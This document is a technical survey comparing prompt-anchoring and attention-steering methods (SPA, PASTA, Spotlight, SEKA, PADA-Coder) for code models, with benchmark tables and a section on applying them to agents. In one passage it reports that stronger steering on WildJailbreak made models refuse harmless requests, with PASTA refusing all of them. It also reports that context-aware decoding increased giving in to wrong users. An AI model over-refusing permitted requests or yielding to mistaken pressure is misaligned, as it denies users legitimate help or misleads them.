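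| Model | One program | Ten programs, no SPA | Triggered SPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeGen 350M | 15.3% | 36.6% | 20.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 66.4% | 73.3% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 75.6% | 84.0% | 88.5% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 33.6% | 58.0% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 81.7% | 88.5% | 86.2% |

For DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, SPA scored higher than ten ordinary programs, so a plain retry is unlikely to explain its whole gain. Random sampling could do better than beam search, though, because beam search tends to produce similar programs. For the other four models, SPA's score lies between the scores for one and ten ordinary programs, so a single retry could score higher or lower than SPA.

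The trigger matters for the comparison with other methods too:

| Method | Gain in Pass@1 (points) | Seconds per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 0 | 7.7 |
| SPA | 7.7 | 9.8 |
| Self-Debugging | 4.2 | 27.3 |
| Self-Planning | 3.6 | 21.6 |
| Self-Edit | 1.8 | 26.4 |
| ReAct | 1.3 | 28.8 |
| PASTA | 1.2 | 48.8 |

Self-Debugging and Self-Edit show the model its test errors and ask for a corrected program, which also gives it more than one attempt. Self-Planning asks for a plan before the code and doesn't need tests, so it is better compared with SPA's always-on gain of 4.7 points on HumanEval, which is only about one point more than Self-Planning's gain. ReAct alternates between reasoning and actions, and PASTA changes attention inside the model. SPA's advantage in speed is more certain than its advantage in accuracy, since the alternatives make the model write much more text.

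### Choosing the anchoring strength

Tian and Zhang tuned ω separately for each model and benchmark. They searched for the best value on a fifth of the tasks, measured Pass@1 on the rest, and repeated this for each fifth. The paper recommends 1.25 as a value that works in all settings, but the best values in its own appendix vary a good deal:

| Model | Best ω on HumanEval | Range across the five subsets | Best ω on MBPP |
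| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeGen 350M | 1.20 | 1.05–1.30 | 1.35 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 1.05 | 1.00–1.10 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 1.28 | 1.20–1.35 | 1.25 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 1.60 | 1.50–1.65 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 1.35 | 1.25–1.40 | 1.30 |

On one subset, the best strength for DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B was 1.00, which means not using SPA.

The appendix also tests values of ω tuned on a different benchmark or model. With SPA always on, an ω tuned on the same model and benchmark raised scores by an average of 4.4 points on the two HumanEval versions and 2.9 on the two MBPP versions. An ω tuned on the other benchmark still raised them by 2.0 and 2.5. Using an ω tuned on a different model removed almost all the benefit, changing scores by −0.3 and +0.4.

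This seems to conflict with another result in the same appendix, where a fixed strength still gained 5.0 points. The trigger probably explains the difference. The appendix lists that gain next to tuned SPA's 7.7 points, which is well above any average gain from the always-on version, so both figures probably come from the triggered version. With the trigger, a badly chosen ω can waste time but can't lower the score. Without reliable tests, users have little basis for using 1.25 on a new model unless they first try it on a few dozen tasks.

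Tian and Zhang also propose a strength that varies by token, to remove the need for tuning:

ωₜ = λ · (1 − pₜ)

Here pₜ is the token's probability in the unmodified model and λ is a constant. Tokens the model already favours get a smaller adjustment. An implementation needs to add the weighted difference to the full logits, because adding it to the masked logits, as in the original derivation, would remove the prompt's influence from the tokens the model is most sure of. *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) uses confidence more simply, applying a similar contrast only where the model is uncertain, which also saves computation.

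### Which words to anchor

If models fail because they forget particular words, anchoring those words ought to work best. Tian and Zhang tested this with labels from Kou and colleagues, who had asked programmers to mark the important words in HumanEval and MBPP tasks. They tuned ω separately for each choice of anchored text. The average gains on HumanEval were:

| Anchored text | Gain in Pass@1 (points) |
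| --- | --- |
| The description in words | 5.5 |
| Description and test cases | 5.1 |
| Description and code | 4.9 |
| Description, code and test cases | 4.8 |
| Only the words that programmers marked | 3.7 |

The first four are too close to rank with confidence, since one HumanEval task is worth 0.6 points. But anchoring the marked words was also the least effective choice on MBPP and on both benchmarks with stricter tests. Tian and Zhang suggest that different words matter at different points in generation, and that apparently empty tokens such as separators help the model generate correctly. Both explanations are plausible, but the result still fits poorly with the idea that anchoring works by restoring attention to a specific word the model has lost, such as "uppercase". Anchoring seems more likely to help by pushing the output towards the task description in general.

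### Computation and memory

SPA runs the model twice for every token it writes. With the trigger, Tian and Zhang found that generation took 1.27 times as long as normal on average. They put the time for each rerun at 0.6 times that of an ordinary run, which is surprisingly low given that a rerun writes a whole new program and their code performs the two passes one after the other. Using SPA all the time should take closer to twice as long as normal, in line with what Sanchez and colleagues found for guidance. Running the two passes in parallel saves time but needs more memory.

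The paper uses a mistaken formula to estimate the extra memory at 390 MB. It multiplies the vocabulary size by the embedding length, but the model produces only one logit for each token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and two bytes per logit, the logits take 100 KB. Most of the extra memory goes to a second cache of keys and values for the masked run. For CodeLlama 7B at 16-bit precision, this cache takes about 0.5 MB per token, so a 200-token prompt and 400 tokens of code need about 300 MB. This total is close to the paper's figure, but it grows with the length of the text.

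### Longer prompts and larger gains

Tian and Zhang's most direct argument that SPA repairs dilution comes from sorting the HumanEval tasks by prompt length. They divided them into three equal groups and kept SPA on for every task:

| | Short prompts | Medium prompts | Long prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average Pass@1 without SPA | 74.3% | 49.2% | 30.8% |
| Average gain with SPA (points) | 1.1 | 3.2 | 11.7 |

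They argue that longer prompts cause more dilution, so SPA has more to correct. Each group has only about 55 tasks, so one task is worth 1.8 points. The average gain on short prompts is less than one task per model, and two models' scores fell by exactly one task.

DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B also accounts for a large part of the pattern, with gains of 14.5 points on medium prompts and 26.0 on long ones. Without it, the average gains on short, medium and long prompts are 1.6, 1.0 and 8.8 points, so only the long prompts stand out. The model's results are also inconsistent with the rest of the paper. Its gains average 12.9 points over the three equal groups, but its always-on gain on all of HumanEval was 3.1.

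Long prompts tend to come with harder tasks, where the model fails more often and SPA has more failures to fix. This doesn't fully explain SPA's larger gain on long prompts, because its net gain also rose as a share of failures, from about 4% on short prompts to 6% on medium ones and 17% on long ones. But the failures may also differ in kind, since a long description has more requirements to overlook, even if the model starts overlooking them at the first token.

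The larger problem is that a longer prompt should get a larger share of attention, whereas a longer output should reduce the prompt's share. If attention is spread evenly, then at the end of a 300-token program a 100-token prompt gets 25% of it and a 300-token prompt gets 50%. Xiang proves an upper limit on the prompt's share that also rises with the length of the prompt and falls with the length of the text after it. So dilution by generated code should be milder for long prompts, unless they also lead to much longer programs. A single word such as "uppercase" may still get less attention in a long prompt, but that would be because it competes with the rest of the prompt, not with the generated code.

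A better test would sort tasks by the length of the program SPA has to repair and compare prompts of similar length and difficulty. If the dilution explanation is right, SPA's advantage should grow with the distance between the prompt and the first broken requirement.

### Why a gain does not implicate attention

The difference between the full and masked logits captures the anchored text's entire effect on the output, whether through attention, feed-forward layers or tokens that relay information. Amplifying this difference can correct errors that arise from different causes.

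In the worked example, the masked model already scores `aeiou` 0.9 higher than the correct continuation. That gap could come from training data in which most vowel-counting programs use lowercase letters. The prompt shifts the scores 0.8 in the other direction, which is not quite enough to close the gap. SPA fixes the mistake by amplifying that shift, but the mistake could occur without any decline in the model's attention to the prompt.

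SPA is a weak remedy when the prompt's influence has faded a lot. Suppose that later in a program the anchored text adds only half as much to each logit, 0.5 for the right token and 0.1 for the wrong one. The full logits are then 1.5 and 2.0, and the choice flips only when ω exceeds 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. All the tuned strengths are well below that. A constant ω of 1.25 adds a quarter of the remaining influence, so the correction is smallest where dilution is worst. Xiang's comparison of a growing boost with a constant one would be easy to repeat by varying ω.

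Gains on very short answers are also hard to attribute to dilution, because almost no generated text competes with the prompt. Sanchez and colleagues found that guidance improved results on most of the standard benchmarks they tested, where answers are often one or two tokens long. On LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, LLaMA 7B reached 81% with γ = 1.5. Tian and Zhang report a result that does suggest dilution. With Llama 3.1 8B, SPA gained nothing on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU and 9.8 points on HumanEval, a difference they attribute to output length. But SPA gained only 1.1 points on maths problems that require several steps of working, so output length can't be the only factor.

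Research on image-reading models has run into the same difficulty. There, the formula contrasts the logits for a clean image with those for a distorted one to try to stop the model from describing objects that aren't in the picture. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) discusses earlier work arguing that the gains on a popular yes-or-no benchmark are misleading. It then tracks the lead of "Yes" over "No" through the model's layers to find where the error arises and how the contrast affects it.

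A similar analysis for code could start with the tasks that SPA fixes. The researcher would find the first token where the original and corrected programs differ, then record the logits of both tokens with the full prompt and with the masked one. If dilution caused the error, the prompt should shift the logits toward the right token less at that point than when the same choice comes early in a program. As a placebo, the researcher could also mask an unrelated passage of the same length, tune ω in the same way, and measure how much of the gain remains.

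### Evidence from newer models

The newest model in Tian and Zhang's experiments is Llama 3.1 8B, from July 2024. SPA raised its HumanEval score from 63.4% to about 73%, so the benefit was not limited to the oldest models. Replications on code models from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find.

HumanEval would no longer be a good test of prompt anchoring. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (2025) reports best scores of 96.3% and 97.0% for two Qwen3-Coder models. At 97%, only about five tasks are left to fix. A new test would need requests with many separate requirements and checks for each.

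Researchers still use the formula with newer models, but mostly for other purposes. *Accept or Repair* (2026) applies it to Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 when they answer questions about a passage. The contrasting prompt leaves out the passage, replaces it with one from another example, or reverses the instruction. *Execution Guided Line-by-Line Code Generation* (2025) is closer to SPA's purpose. It runs candidate continuations of a program, adds the results to the prompt, and uses guidance to amplify their effect. It also tries many combinations of settings and increases γ step by step, so each task gets many attempts, which again raises the question of a fair retry control.

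Amplifying part of the context can backfire on a recent model. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) tests context-aware decoding on Qwen3.5-4B. With this method, which contrasts logits with and without a piece of context, a measure of how readily the model gives in to user pressure rose from 31.7% to 45.0%. The method amplifies whatever influence the chosen text has, even when the text comes from a user who is wrong.

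## Raising attention to the prompt inside the model

Attention steering changes the model's attention while it generates text, so it acts on the supposed cause of the failure more directly than SPA does. It also requires deeper access than SPA, because the user must be able to run and modify the model's code.

The simplest methods raise the total attention on the anchored text and leave its distribution within that text alone. If s is the anchored text's attention share in some head, the head's output is

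output = s · (average over the anchored text) + (1 − s) · (average over everything else)

where both averages are of value vectors, weighted by attention. Steering replaces s with a larger share. Three published rules for doing this give very different results:

| Share before | PASTA (α = 0.01) | Split-softmax (k = 0.5) | Spotlight (target 10%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 9% | 3% | 9% |
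| 1% | 50% | 10% | 9% |
| 4% | 81% | 20% | 9% |
| 10% | 92% | 32% | 10% |
| 30% | 98% | 55% | 30% |

### PASTA: a strong push in a few heads

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, introduced PASTA, short for Post-hoc Attention Steering Approach. In each steered head, it multiplies the attention weight of every token outside the anchored text by α and then rescales all the weights so that they sum to one. The new share is

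s′ = s / (s + α(1 − s))

They set α to 0.01, which has the same effect as adding ln(100), or about 4.6, to the attention score of every anchored token. If attention is otherwise even, this is equivalent to making the rest of the context a hundred times shorter. The anchored tokens' share of attention still falls as text accumulates, but much later.

Steering this strongly would disable a head that has to attend to the last few tokens, so PASTA first searches for heads it can steer without hurting performance. It steers one head at a time, measures performance on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks, and ranks the heads for each task. It then steers only the heads that rank near the top on every task. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, so profiling it on four tasks means processing about four million examples, but this is done only once per model. Steering between 50 and 100 heads gave the best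 results, and steering all of them was worse.

One test shows what can go wrong. The model read a short biography and had to give the person's occupation in JSON, a structured data format, and PASTA anchored the instruction at the end. The first number in each cell is the percentage of outputs that were valid JSON, and the second is the percentage that were valid and contained the right occupation.

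| Method | LLaMA-7B | GPT-J |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain prompt | 60.0 / 54.9 | 28.8 / 25.1 |
| Three worked examples in the prompt | 84.9 / 73.6 | 84.2 / 72.7 |
| PASTA, heads chosen using other tasks | 88.2 / 49.1 | 46.7 / 34.7 |
| PASTA, heads chosen using this task too | 96.6 / 85.1 | 91.5 / 18.6 |

With the last setting, GPT-J almost always produced JSON, but the proportion of valid outputs with the right occupation fell from 87% to 20%. This is probably because the steered heads attended almost entirely to the instruction and no longer picked up information from the biography. A code model could fail in the same way, following an anchored rule about naming or imports but writing a function that computes the wrong thing. Evaluations of steering on code therefore need functional tests as well as a check for the anchored requirement.

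Tian and Zhang compared PASTA with SPA on three older code models. PASTA raised Pass@1 on HumanEval by 1.22 points and SPA by 7.32, or two and twelve of the 164 tasks. The gap probably overstates SPA's advantage, because the 7.32 seems to come from the triggered version. With SPA always on, even the three models that gained most, out of six in the main experiments, averaged no more than 6.3 points. PASTA's small gain also depends on its choice of attention heads, and the heads that help with biographies may not be the ones that help with programs.

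### Split-softmax: more help where the share is lower

Split-softmax, which Li and colleagues proposed for chatbots, works in every head and layer and needs no profiling. It raises the system prompt's share π to a power k between 0 and 1:

- it multiplies each system-prompt token's weight by πᵏ / π;
- it multiplies every other token's weight by (1 − πᵏ) / (1 − π).

The new weights sum to πᵏ + (1 − πᵏ), which is 1. Setting k to 1 changes nothing, and smaller values increase the prompt's share more. If k is 0.5 and the system prompt has 4% of a head's attention, its share rises to 20%, because the square root of 0.04 is 0.2. Each prompt token then gets five times its old weight, and each other token keeps 83% of its own.

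The boost grows as the share falls, multiplying a share of 25% by two and a share of 1% by ten. This slows dilution but doesn't stop it. When doubling the text halves the original share, the steered share falls by about 29%. SPA's ω is fixed, so it doesn't adjust in this way. However, a growing boost did no better than a constant one in Xiang's small-model experiments, which gives some reason to doubt that the adjustment matters much.

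Attention sinks are a problem for this formula because it sums the weights from the first token of the system prompt onwards. Suppose the first token is a sink with 50% of the attention and the rest of the system prompt has 2%. With k = 0.5, the system prompt's total rises from 52% to 72%, but the sink's share rises from 50% to 69%, while the rest of the prompt only goes from 2% to 2.8%. The conversation drops from 48% to 28%. Leaving the first token out of the boosted group would avoid this.

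Li and colleagues also asked questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, midway through conversations with Llama 2 70B chat. Stronger split-softmax settings kept the chatbot closer to its system prompt but lowered its MMLU score. Classifier-free guidance and repeating the system prompt had the same tradeoff, so the researchers compared the three methods at settings that lowered MMLU accuracy by the same amount. This is good practice for code too, where the equivalent measure would be the drop in score on tasks the model already solves. They did not test split-softmax on code generation.

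### Spotlight: a minimum share

Venkateswaran and Contractor (2026), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, set a minimum share for the anchored text and intervene only in heads that fall below it. The user marks the instructions, and the method, called Spotlight, computes their current share s in each head for each new token. If s is below a target t, it adds

ln(t / s)

to the attention scores of the marked tokens before softmax. They used a target of 10% for every model and task.

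The correction slightly undershoots its target. With s at 4%, it multiplies the marked tokens' weights by 2.5, which would raise their share to 10% if all the weights still summed to 1. They now sum to 1.06, so the share is 0.10/1.06, or 9.4%. Venkateswaran and Contractor prove that the share always lies between t/(1 + t) and t. With their 10% target, a steered head therefore gives the marked instructions between 9.1% and 10% of its attention, however long the text gets. The formula for b in the two-by-two test would hit the target exactly.

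Spotlight may do nothing for a short program if the user marks the whole prompt. If attention is spread evenly across tokens, a 200-token prompt receives more than 10% of it until the model has written 1,800 tokens. A marked 10-token phrase falls below 10% once the context holds more than 90 other tokens. The method therefore suits a few short constraints better than a long task description.

The main test used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a script can check, such as a minimum number of words. Seven models from 2023 and 2024, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, met every requirement on an average of 43.0% of prompts without steering, 43.9% with PASTA and 50.7% with Spotlight. Another language model had first rewritten the prompts to separate the instructions from the task, which makes the instructions easy to mark. Coding requests often mix the two, as in "count the uppercase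 vowels".

In five-turn conversations, Spotlight cut the average loss of accuracy between the first and last turns from 18.2% to 9.3%. But in a related comparison, repeating the instructions at every turn, without steering, reduced the loss from about 20% to about 5%.

#### Which heads to steer

Spotlight steers every head in every layer, which Zhang and colleagues had found to work poorly. Venkateswaran and Contractor also tested steering fewer heads on Llama 3.1 8B. Steering a single head in one layer, or all the heads in one layer, often made the model perform worse than no steering. Steering one head position across all layers helped, and steering every head in every layer helped most.

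The two results can both be right because the methods differ so much in how strongly they raise attention to the instruction. Suppose a head gives 1% of its attention to the instruction and 99% to the line it is copying. Spotlight would reduce the line's share to about 91%, while PASTA would reduce it to 50%. A mild increase in all heads may therefore be harmless even though an increase as strong as PASTA's in all heads is not.

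Spotlight can break a model too. In one demonstration, an extremely high target made the output incoherent. On WildJailbreak, a test in which the system prompt tells the model to refuse certain harmful requests, raising the target made models refuse more of those requests but also more harmless ones that resembled them. PASTA did worse, making Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refuse every harmless request.

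Venkateswaran and Contractor also report that adding a bias before softmax works better than rescaling the weights afterwards. The position of the change can't be the reason, because adding ln(2.5) to a group of scores gives the same result as multiplying the group's weights by 2.5 and then renormalizing. The version they compared against presumably differed in some other way.

Generation took 3% to 33% longer with Spotlight, depending on the model and dataset. Spotlight also used more memory because it requires access to the attention computation, which rules out some caching optimizations. The answers in these tests were not very long, and Venkateswaran and Contractor leave code generation to future work.

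### Spectral Editing Key Amplification: changing the keys

PASTA has to edit the full matrix of attention weights, so it can't use fast attention code such as FlashAttention, which never stores that matrix. For a text of 4,362 tokens, the matrix has 19 million entries per head.

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, avoid this by editing the key vectors before the model computes any scores. A key belongs to one token, so changing it affects how strongly all later tokens attend to that token. Their method, Spectral Editing Key Amplification (SEKA), adds to each anchored key k a stretched copy of part of itself:

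k′ = k + g·P·k

P is a matrix that keeps only the component of k in certain directions, and g sets the strength. The full version uses two such matrices, with separate strengths, and averages their contributions.

Li, Niu and colleagues find the directions in a preparation stage, where they give the model the same passage alone, with a question that the passage answers, and with an irrelevant question. In some heads, the passage's keys shift in a consistent direction when the question makes them relevant. For each head, singular value decomposition (a standard way of finding the main directions in a matrix) picks out the directions that the keys share most strongly between the neutral and relevant versions. These define the first P, and the weakest directions in the irrelevant version define the second. SEKA then steers only the heads whose keys differ enough between relevant and irrelevant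 questions, which are mostly in the middle and later layers.

Suppose, for example, that the key is (2, 1), P keeps only the first coordinate, and g is 0.2. The edited key is then (2.4, 1).

| Query | Score with (2, 1) | Score with (2.4, 1) | Effect on the token's weight, before normalizing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 1) | 7/√2 = 4.95 | 8.2/√2 = 5.80 | × 2.3 |
| (−1, 3) | 1/√2 = 0.71 | 0.6/√2 = 0.42 | × 0.75 |

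After the edit, the second query attends less to the token. SEKA therefore can't guarantee that attention will increase, and unlike Spotlight, it can't guarantee a particular share of attention. It relies on the queries that matter pointing the same way as the relevant directions. The strength of the edit also stays the same as the context grows, so the share of attention on the steered tokens can still shrink.

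#### SEKA against PASTA and SPA

The experiments used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models from 2025. In CounterFact, the prompt gives an old fact and then a new one that replaces it, and the score is how often the model assigns the new fact a higher probability than the old one. In Bias in Bios, the model names a person's occupation after reading a biography whose first sentence mentions it. The steering methods anchor the new fact in CounterFact and the first sentence in Bias in Bios. The "asterisks" column is a control that puts two asterisks on each side of the same text.

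| Model and test | No steering | Asterisks | PASTA | SPA | SEKA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, CounterFact | 45.0 | 57.7 | 97.2 | 65.2 | 99.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, CounterFact | 37.6 | 45.5 | 76.8 | 84.2 | 98.9 |
| Gemma3-12B, CounterFact | 45.3 | 48.7 | 68.3 | 93.8 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, Bias in Bios | 79.8 | 82.9 | 89.6 | 68.0 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, Bias in Bios | 85.2 | 90.9 | 88.5 | 57.9 | 90.3 |
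| Gemma3-12B, Bias in Bios | 91.3 | 92.9 | 94.7 | 46.9 | 93.0 |

SPA beat PASTA on code, but on Bias in Bios, SPA made all five tested models less accurate than they were without steering. A badly chosen ω might explain part of this, since the best value varies so much. The ranking on HumanEval doesn't carry over to other tasks, and SEKA's lead here isn't evidence that it would win on HumanEval, because none of the main tests involved writing code.

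Putting asterisks around the instruction is easy, but the results vary. In the PASTA experiments of 2023, asterisks cut LLaMA-7B's rate of valid JSON from 60% to 19%. Qwen3-14B, however, gained more on Bias in Bios from asterisks than from SEKA. Any test of steering on a recent code model should therefore include asterisks as a control.

Li, Niu and colleagues also replaced the learned directions with random ones. Qwen3-4B still scored 95.0 on CounterFact, so most of the gain there did not depend on what the preparation stage had learned. A random projection keeps, on average, a fixed fraction of the key's product with any query, so steering with it mostly lengthens the key, and a longer key attracts more attention from queries whose product with it is already positive. The learned directions mattered much more for Gemma3-12B, which scored only 63.1 with random ones. When the researchers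 also steered all heads, Qwen3-4B's score on a pronoun-rewriting task fell to 37.0, from 90.5 without steering, so head selection protects the model from damage in that case.

Another experiment put the answer to a question in one of 30 passages. Models tend to overlook passages in the middle. Steering attention towards the middle passages reversed this pattern, while steering it towards all 30 could make the pattern slightly worse. Emphasis evidently works by making some text stand out from the rest, so a user who anchors everything has little reason to expect a gain.

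On Qwen3-8B, with texts averaging 4,362 tokens, the unmodified model took 0.55 seconds per sample, SEKA 0.58, PASTA 1.58 and SPA 5.87. Tian and Zhang had instead found PASTA about five times as slow as SPA. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the software, since the SPA code could process only one sample at a time. For batches of ten, PASTA needed 23 GB of extra memory and SEKA 0.03 GB.

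PASTA's memory problem may be fixable. The formula at the start of this section uses only two averages and the share s, and a program could compute all three by running FlashAttention once on the anchored text and once on everything else. A program could do the same for split-softmax and Spotlight.

A variant called AdaSEKA learns four sets of directions from different datasets and mixes them according to the query of the prompt's last token. This reduces the tuning needed for each task but raises the time to 0.82 seconds and the extra memory for ten samples to 15.6 GB.

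### PADA-Coder: training a small model where to look

*PADA-Coder*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, is the only one of these methods designed for code. It applies when a model first writes a plan and then writes the program from it. The plan and a report verifying it make the context much longer. According to the paper, this draws the model's attention to irrelevant tokens and to the code it has just written, so it overlooks important constraints. The problem is worst in models with fewer than 8 billion parameters.

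This diagnosis combines dilution with competition from recent code. Under this diagnosis, plans should work as reminders because they restate the requirements close to the code, but they also add text that may dilute attention.

PADA stands for perturbation-verified attention distillation and dynamic alignment. Distillation means training a small "student" model to imitate something about a larger "teacher", in this case where to attend. The method has three parts:

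1. Find the tokens in the plan that are most critical to the student's success.
2. Build a target matrix that sets how attention should fall on those tokens.
3. Align the student's attention with the target, which changes from one plan step to the next.

#### Testing which tokens matter

A perturbation test of a plan works like the δₜ measurement described earlier for prompts. For example, a plan for `count_upper` might first check the type of the input, then go through the even positions, and finally count the uppercase vowels. The word "uppercase" is critical if replacing it with a neutral word makes the correct line of code much less likely, while "then" is not critical if replacing it has no effect.

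This is a sounder basis for a target than a teacher's raw attention, because a large attention weight may fall on an attention sink, which would be pointless for a student to copy. Checking importance for the student also makes sense, because a large teacher may have learned in training what a small model has to get from the plan.

#### A target for each step

The table is an invented example of a target matrix. Each row shows how a model should divide its attention among three key tokens while it writes the code for one step.

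| Step being written | "TypeError" | "even" | "uppercase" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check the input | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Go through the positions | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Count the letters | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

A common way to train towards such a target is to add a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = −log p(correct code) + λ · Σ D(target row, student's row)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The sum runs over the plan steps, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the student divides its attention 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 on the last step, D is 0.54. If it divides its attention 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, D is 0.04. The penalty would therefore push the student to attend more to "uppercase" at the step where it has to choose which letters to count.

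*Improving Reasoning Capabilities in Small Models through Mixture-of-Layers Distillation with Stepwise Attention* (2026) trains small models on a teacher's attention during step-by-step reasoning. Teacher and student may split words into different tokens, which makes their attention hard to compare, so the method uses the same text and the same critical words for both. The two attention matrices then have the same shape, even though the tokens behind each entry differ. In an example from one layer of a teacher, attention to the critical words changed visibly from step to step, and PADA tries to teach its students this kind of pattern.

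SPA gained least when it anchored only the marked words. Tian and Zhang's explanation is that different words matter at different points in a program. A shifting target could also test this explanation, because it emphasizes "TypeError" during the type check and "uppercase" during the count, whereas SPA amplifies the same words throughout.

#### What the gains show

The experiments covered two teachers, three students and seven benchmarks. PADA improved Pass@1 by up to 16.7% and had a better overall average than the previous best methods. The 16.7% is the largest gain among up to 42 combinations, so the typical gain is smaller. The size of the gain also depends on whether the figure is relative. A model that starts at 30% would reach 35% with a relative gain of 16.7%, but 46.7% with a gain of 16.7 percentage points.

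Distillation also makes it harder to credit attention for the gain. A student trained on a teacher's plans and programs would probably improve without any attention target. Three comparisons would isolate its contribution:

- the same training data with λ set to zero;
- a target that emphasizes randomly chosen plan tokens;
- a fixed target that emphasizes all the key tokens equally at every step.

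If the full method clearly beat the first two, some of the gain would come from attention to the right tokens. Beating the third would show that the timing matters. The results would point to dilution only if the advantage over ordinary distillation also grew with the length of the plan and the code before the current step.

The paper's lay summary describes PADA correcting the model's focus as it writes. If some of the alignment does happen during generation, the method would have runtime overhead like that of the other steering methods. If it all happens in training, the finished student runs at its normal speed on ordinary software. The evidence is about small models, and the summary's comparison with "massive, expensive top-tier AI systems" concerns scores, so it doesn't show that large models would benefit too.

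### Anchors in the code

*AnCoder* (2026) uses "anchor" to mean a structurally important token of the program itself, and it gives the prompt no special emphasis. It is a diffusion model, which starts with a program of blanks and fills them in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. With anchors based on the program's structure, Pass@1 on HumanEval was 5.45%, compared with 4.80% without anchors, a difference of about one task. The share of programs with valid syntax rose from 72.2% to 74.7%. Anchoring only keywords lowered Pass@1 slightly. These results are about building well-formed programs and have little bearing on whether a model forgets its instructions.

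### Choosing a method

People who can only prompt a model can't use any of these methods. Their nearest substitutes are marking the instruction with asterisks or repeating it. For people who run their own models, SEKA adds the least overhead and Spotlight is the easiest to set up. Only PASTA and PADA-Coder have results on code.

| Method | Access needed | Preparation | Extra time | Works with FlashAttention | Evidence on code |
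| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PASTA | Attention weights in selected heads | Profile every head on sample tasks | 1.03 s on a 0.55 s run | Not as published | 1.22 points on HumanEval, three older models |
| Split-softmax | Attention weights in all heads | Choose k | One rescaling per head, no second run | Not as published | None |
| Spotlight | Attention scores in all heads | Choose a target share | 3% to 33% | Not as published | None |
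| SEKA | Key vectors in selected heads | Learn directions, then tune strengths and head selection | 0.03 s on a 0.55 s run | Yes | None in the main tests |
| PADA-Coder | The student's weights, for training | Find key tokens and train the student with a teacher | None if alignment ends with training | Yes, if alignment ends with training | Pass@1 gains of up to 16.7%, small models |

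## Using prompt anchoring in multi-turn agents

SPA and the attention-steering methods were built for one prompt and one answer. Anchoring would work differently in an agent's run because the instructions change, the context grows to many times the length of the prompt, and mistakes can have consequences outside the text. Most of the direct evidence comes from a 2024 experiment on chatbots and from agent experiments with related methods.

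### Which instruction to anchor

For a single program, a user can anchor the whole task description, which gave the best results with SPA. An agent's trajectory, however, contains several texts that could count as the instruction, and they stay valid for different lengths of time. *OPRD* (2026), a method for training coding agents, separates constraints that hold for the whole run, such as which files the agent may change, from feedback that usually applies to one decision, such as a test error. Repeating that feedback in every later turn can give the agent irrelevant or conflicting guidance, and anchoring it would carry the same risk.

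| Text to anchor | How long it applies | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | The whole run, unless someone edits it | Most of it is irrelevant to any one action |
| User's task | Until the user changes it | The agent keeps following requirements that the user has withdrawn |
| Later correction | From that turn on | The agent neglects the parts of the task that the correction left alone |
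| Current plan | Until the agent revises it | Any mistake in the plan gets stronger |
| Test error or tool result | Usually the next few actions | The agent returns to a problem it has already fixed |

Suppose the user first asks for `count_upper` to raise a `TypeError` when the input is not a string, and thirty turns later asks for it to return 0 instead. The agent is about to write the body of the type check, and SPA is still anchoring the original task. These invented logits show what could happen:

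| | `return` | `raise` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original task masked (ω = 0) | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Full context (ω = 1) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| ω = 1.25 | 1.95 | 1.825 |
| ω = 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.15 |

Without anchoring, the agent follows the correction, but once ω exceeds about 1.33, it goes back to raising the error. This threshold is within the range of best strengths that Tian and Zhang found on HumanEval, so an ordinary setting could undo a correction.

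Models already handle such changes badly. *Beyond Continuity* reports that they often miss a user's change of topic and carry over irrelevant context from earlier turns. The coding agents that Wen and colleagues tested had particular trouble with rules that replaced older ones. An agent that uses anchoring therefore needs a list of the instructions in force, and a person or program has to update it when they change.

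Plans also go out of date. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Interaction History into Execution State*, point out that a coding agent's trajectory can contain hundreds of actions and observations, with no indication of which observations still describe the project. A plan to fix line 40 of a file may be wrong ten edits later, and anchoring the outdated plan would make the agent more likely to act on it.

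### Deciding when to intervene

When a model writes a single program, a failed test can trigger SPA. Agents rarely have a signal this reliable. *HE-SNR* (2026) describes how SWE-bench evaluates the final patch with a hidden test suite, which the agent can't use as a trigger. The agent can run the project's own tests or write new ones, but half-finished code often fails them simply because it is incomplete. Tests also miss many rule violations, as Wen and colleagues' benchmark showed.

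Discarding a failed attempt is also harder. The software can save the files and the trajectory before each action and restore them later, but it can't unsend an email or take back a payment. For irreversible actions, the decision to intervene has to come before any failure occurs.

Leaving SPA on for the whole run removes the need for a trigger but could spoil any action, just as always-on SPA broke some working programs on HumanEval. If anchoring independently spoiled only 1% of the actions in a 50-action run, about 40% of runs would contain at least one spoiled action. An agent could notice and repair many of these mistakes, but not the irreversible ones.

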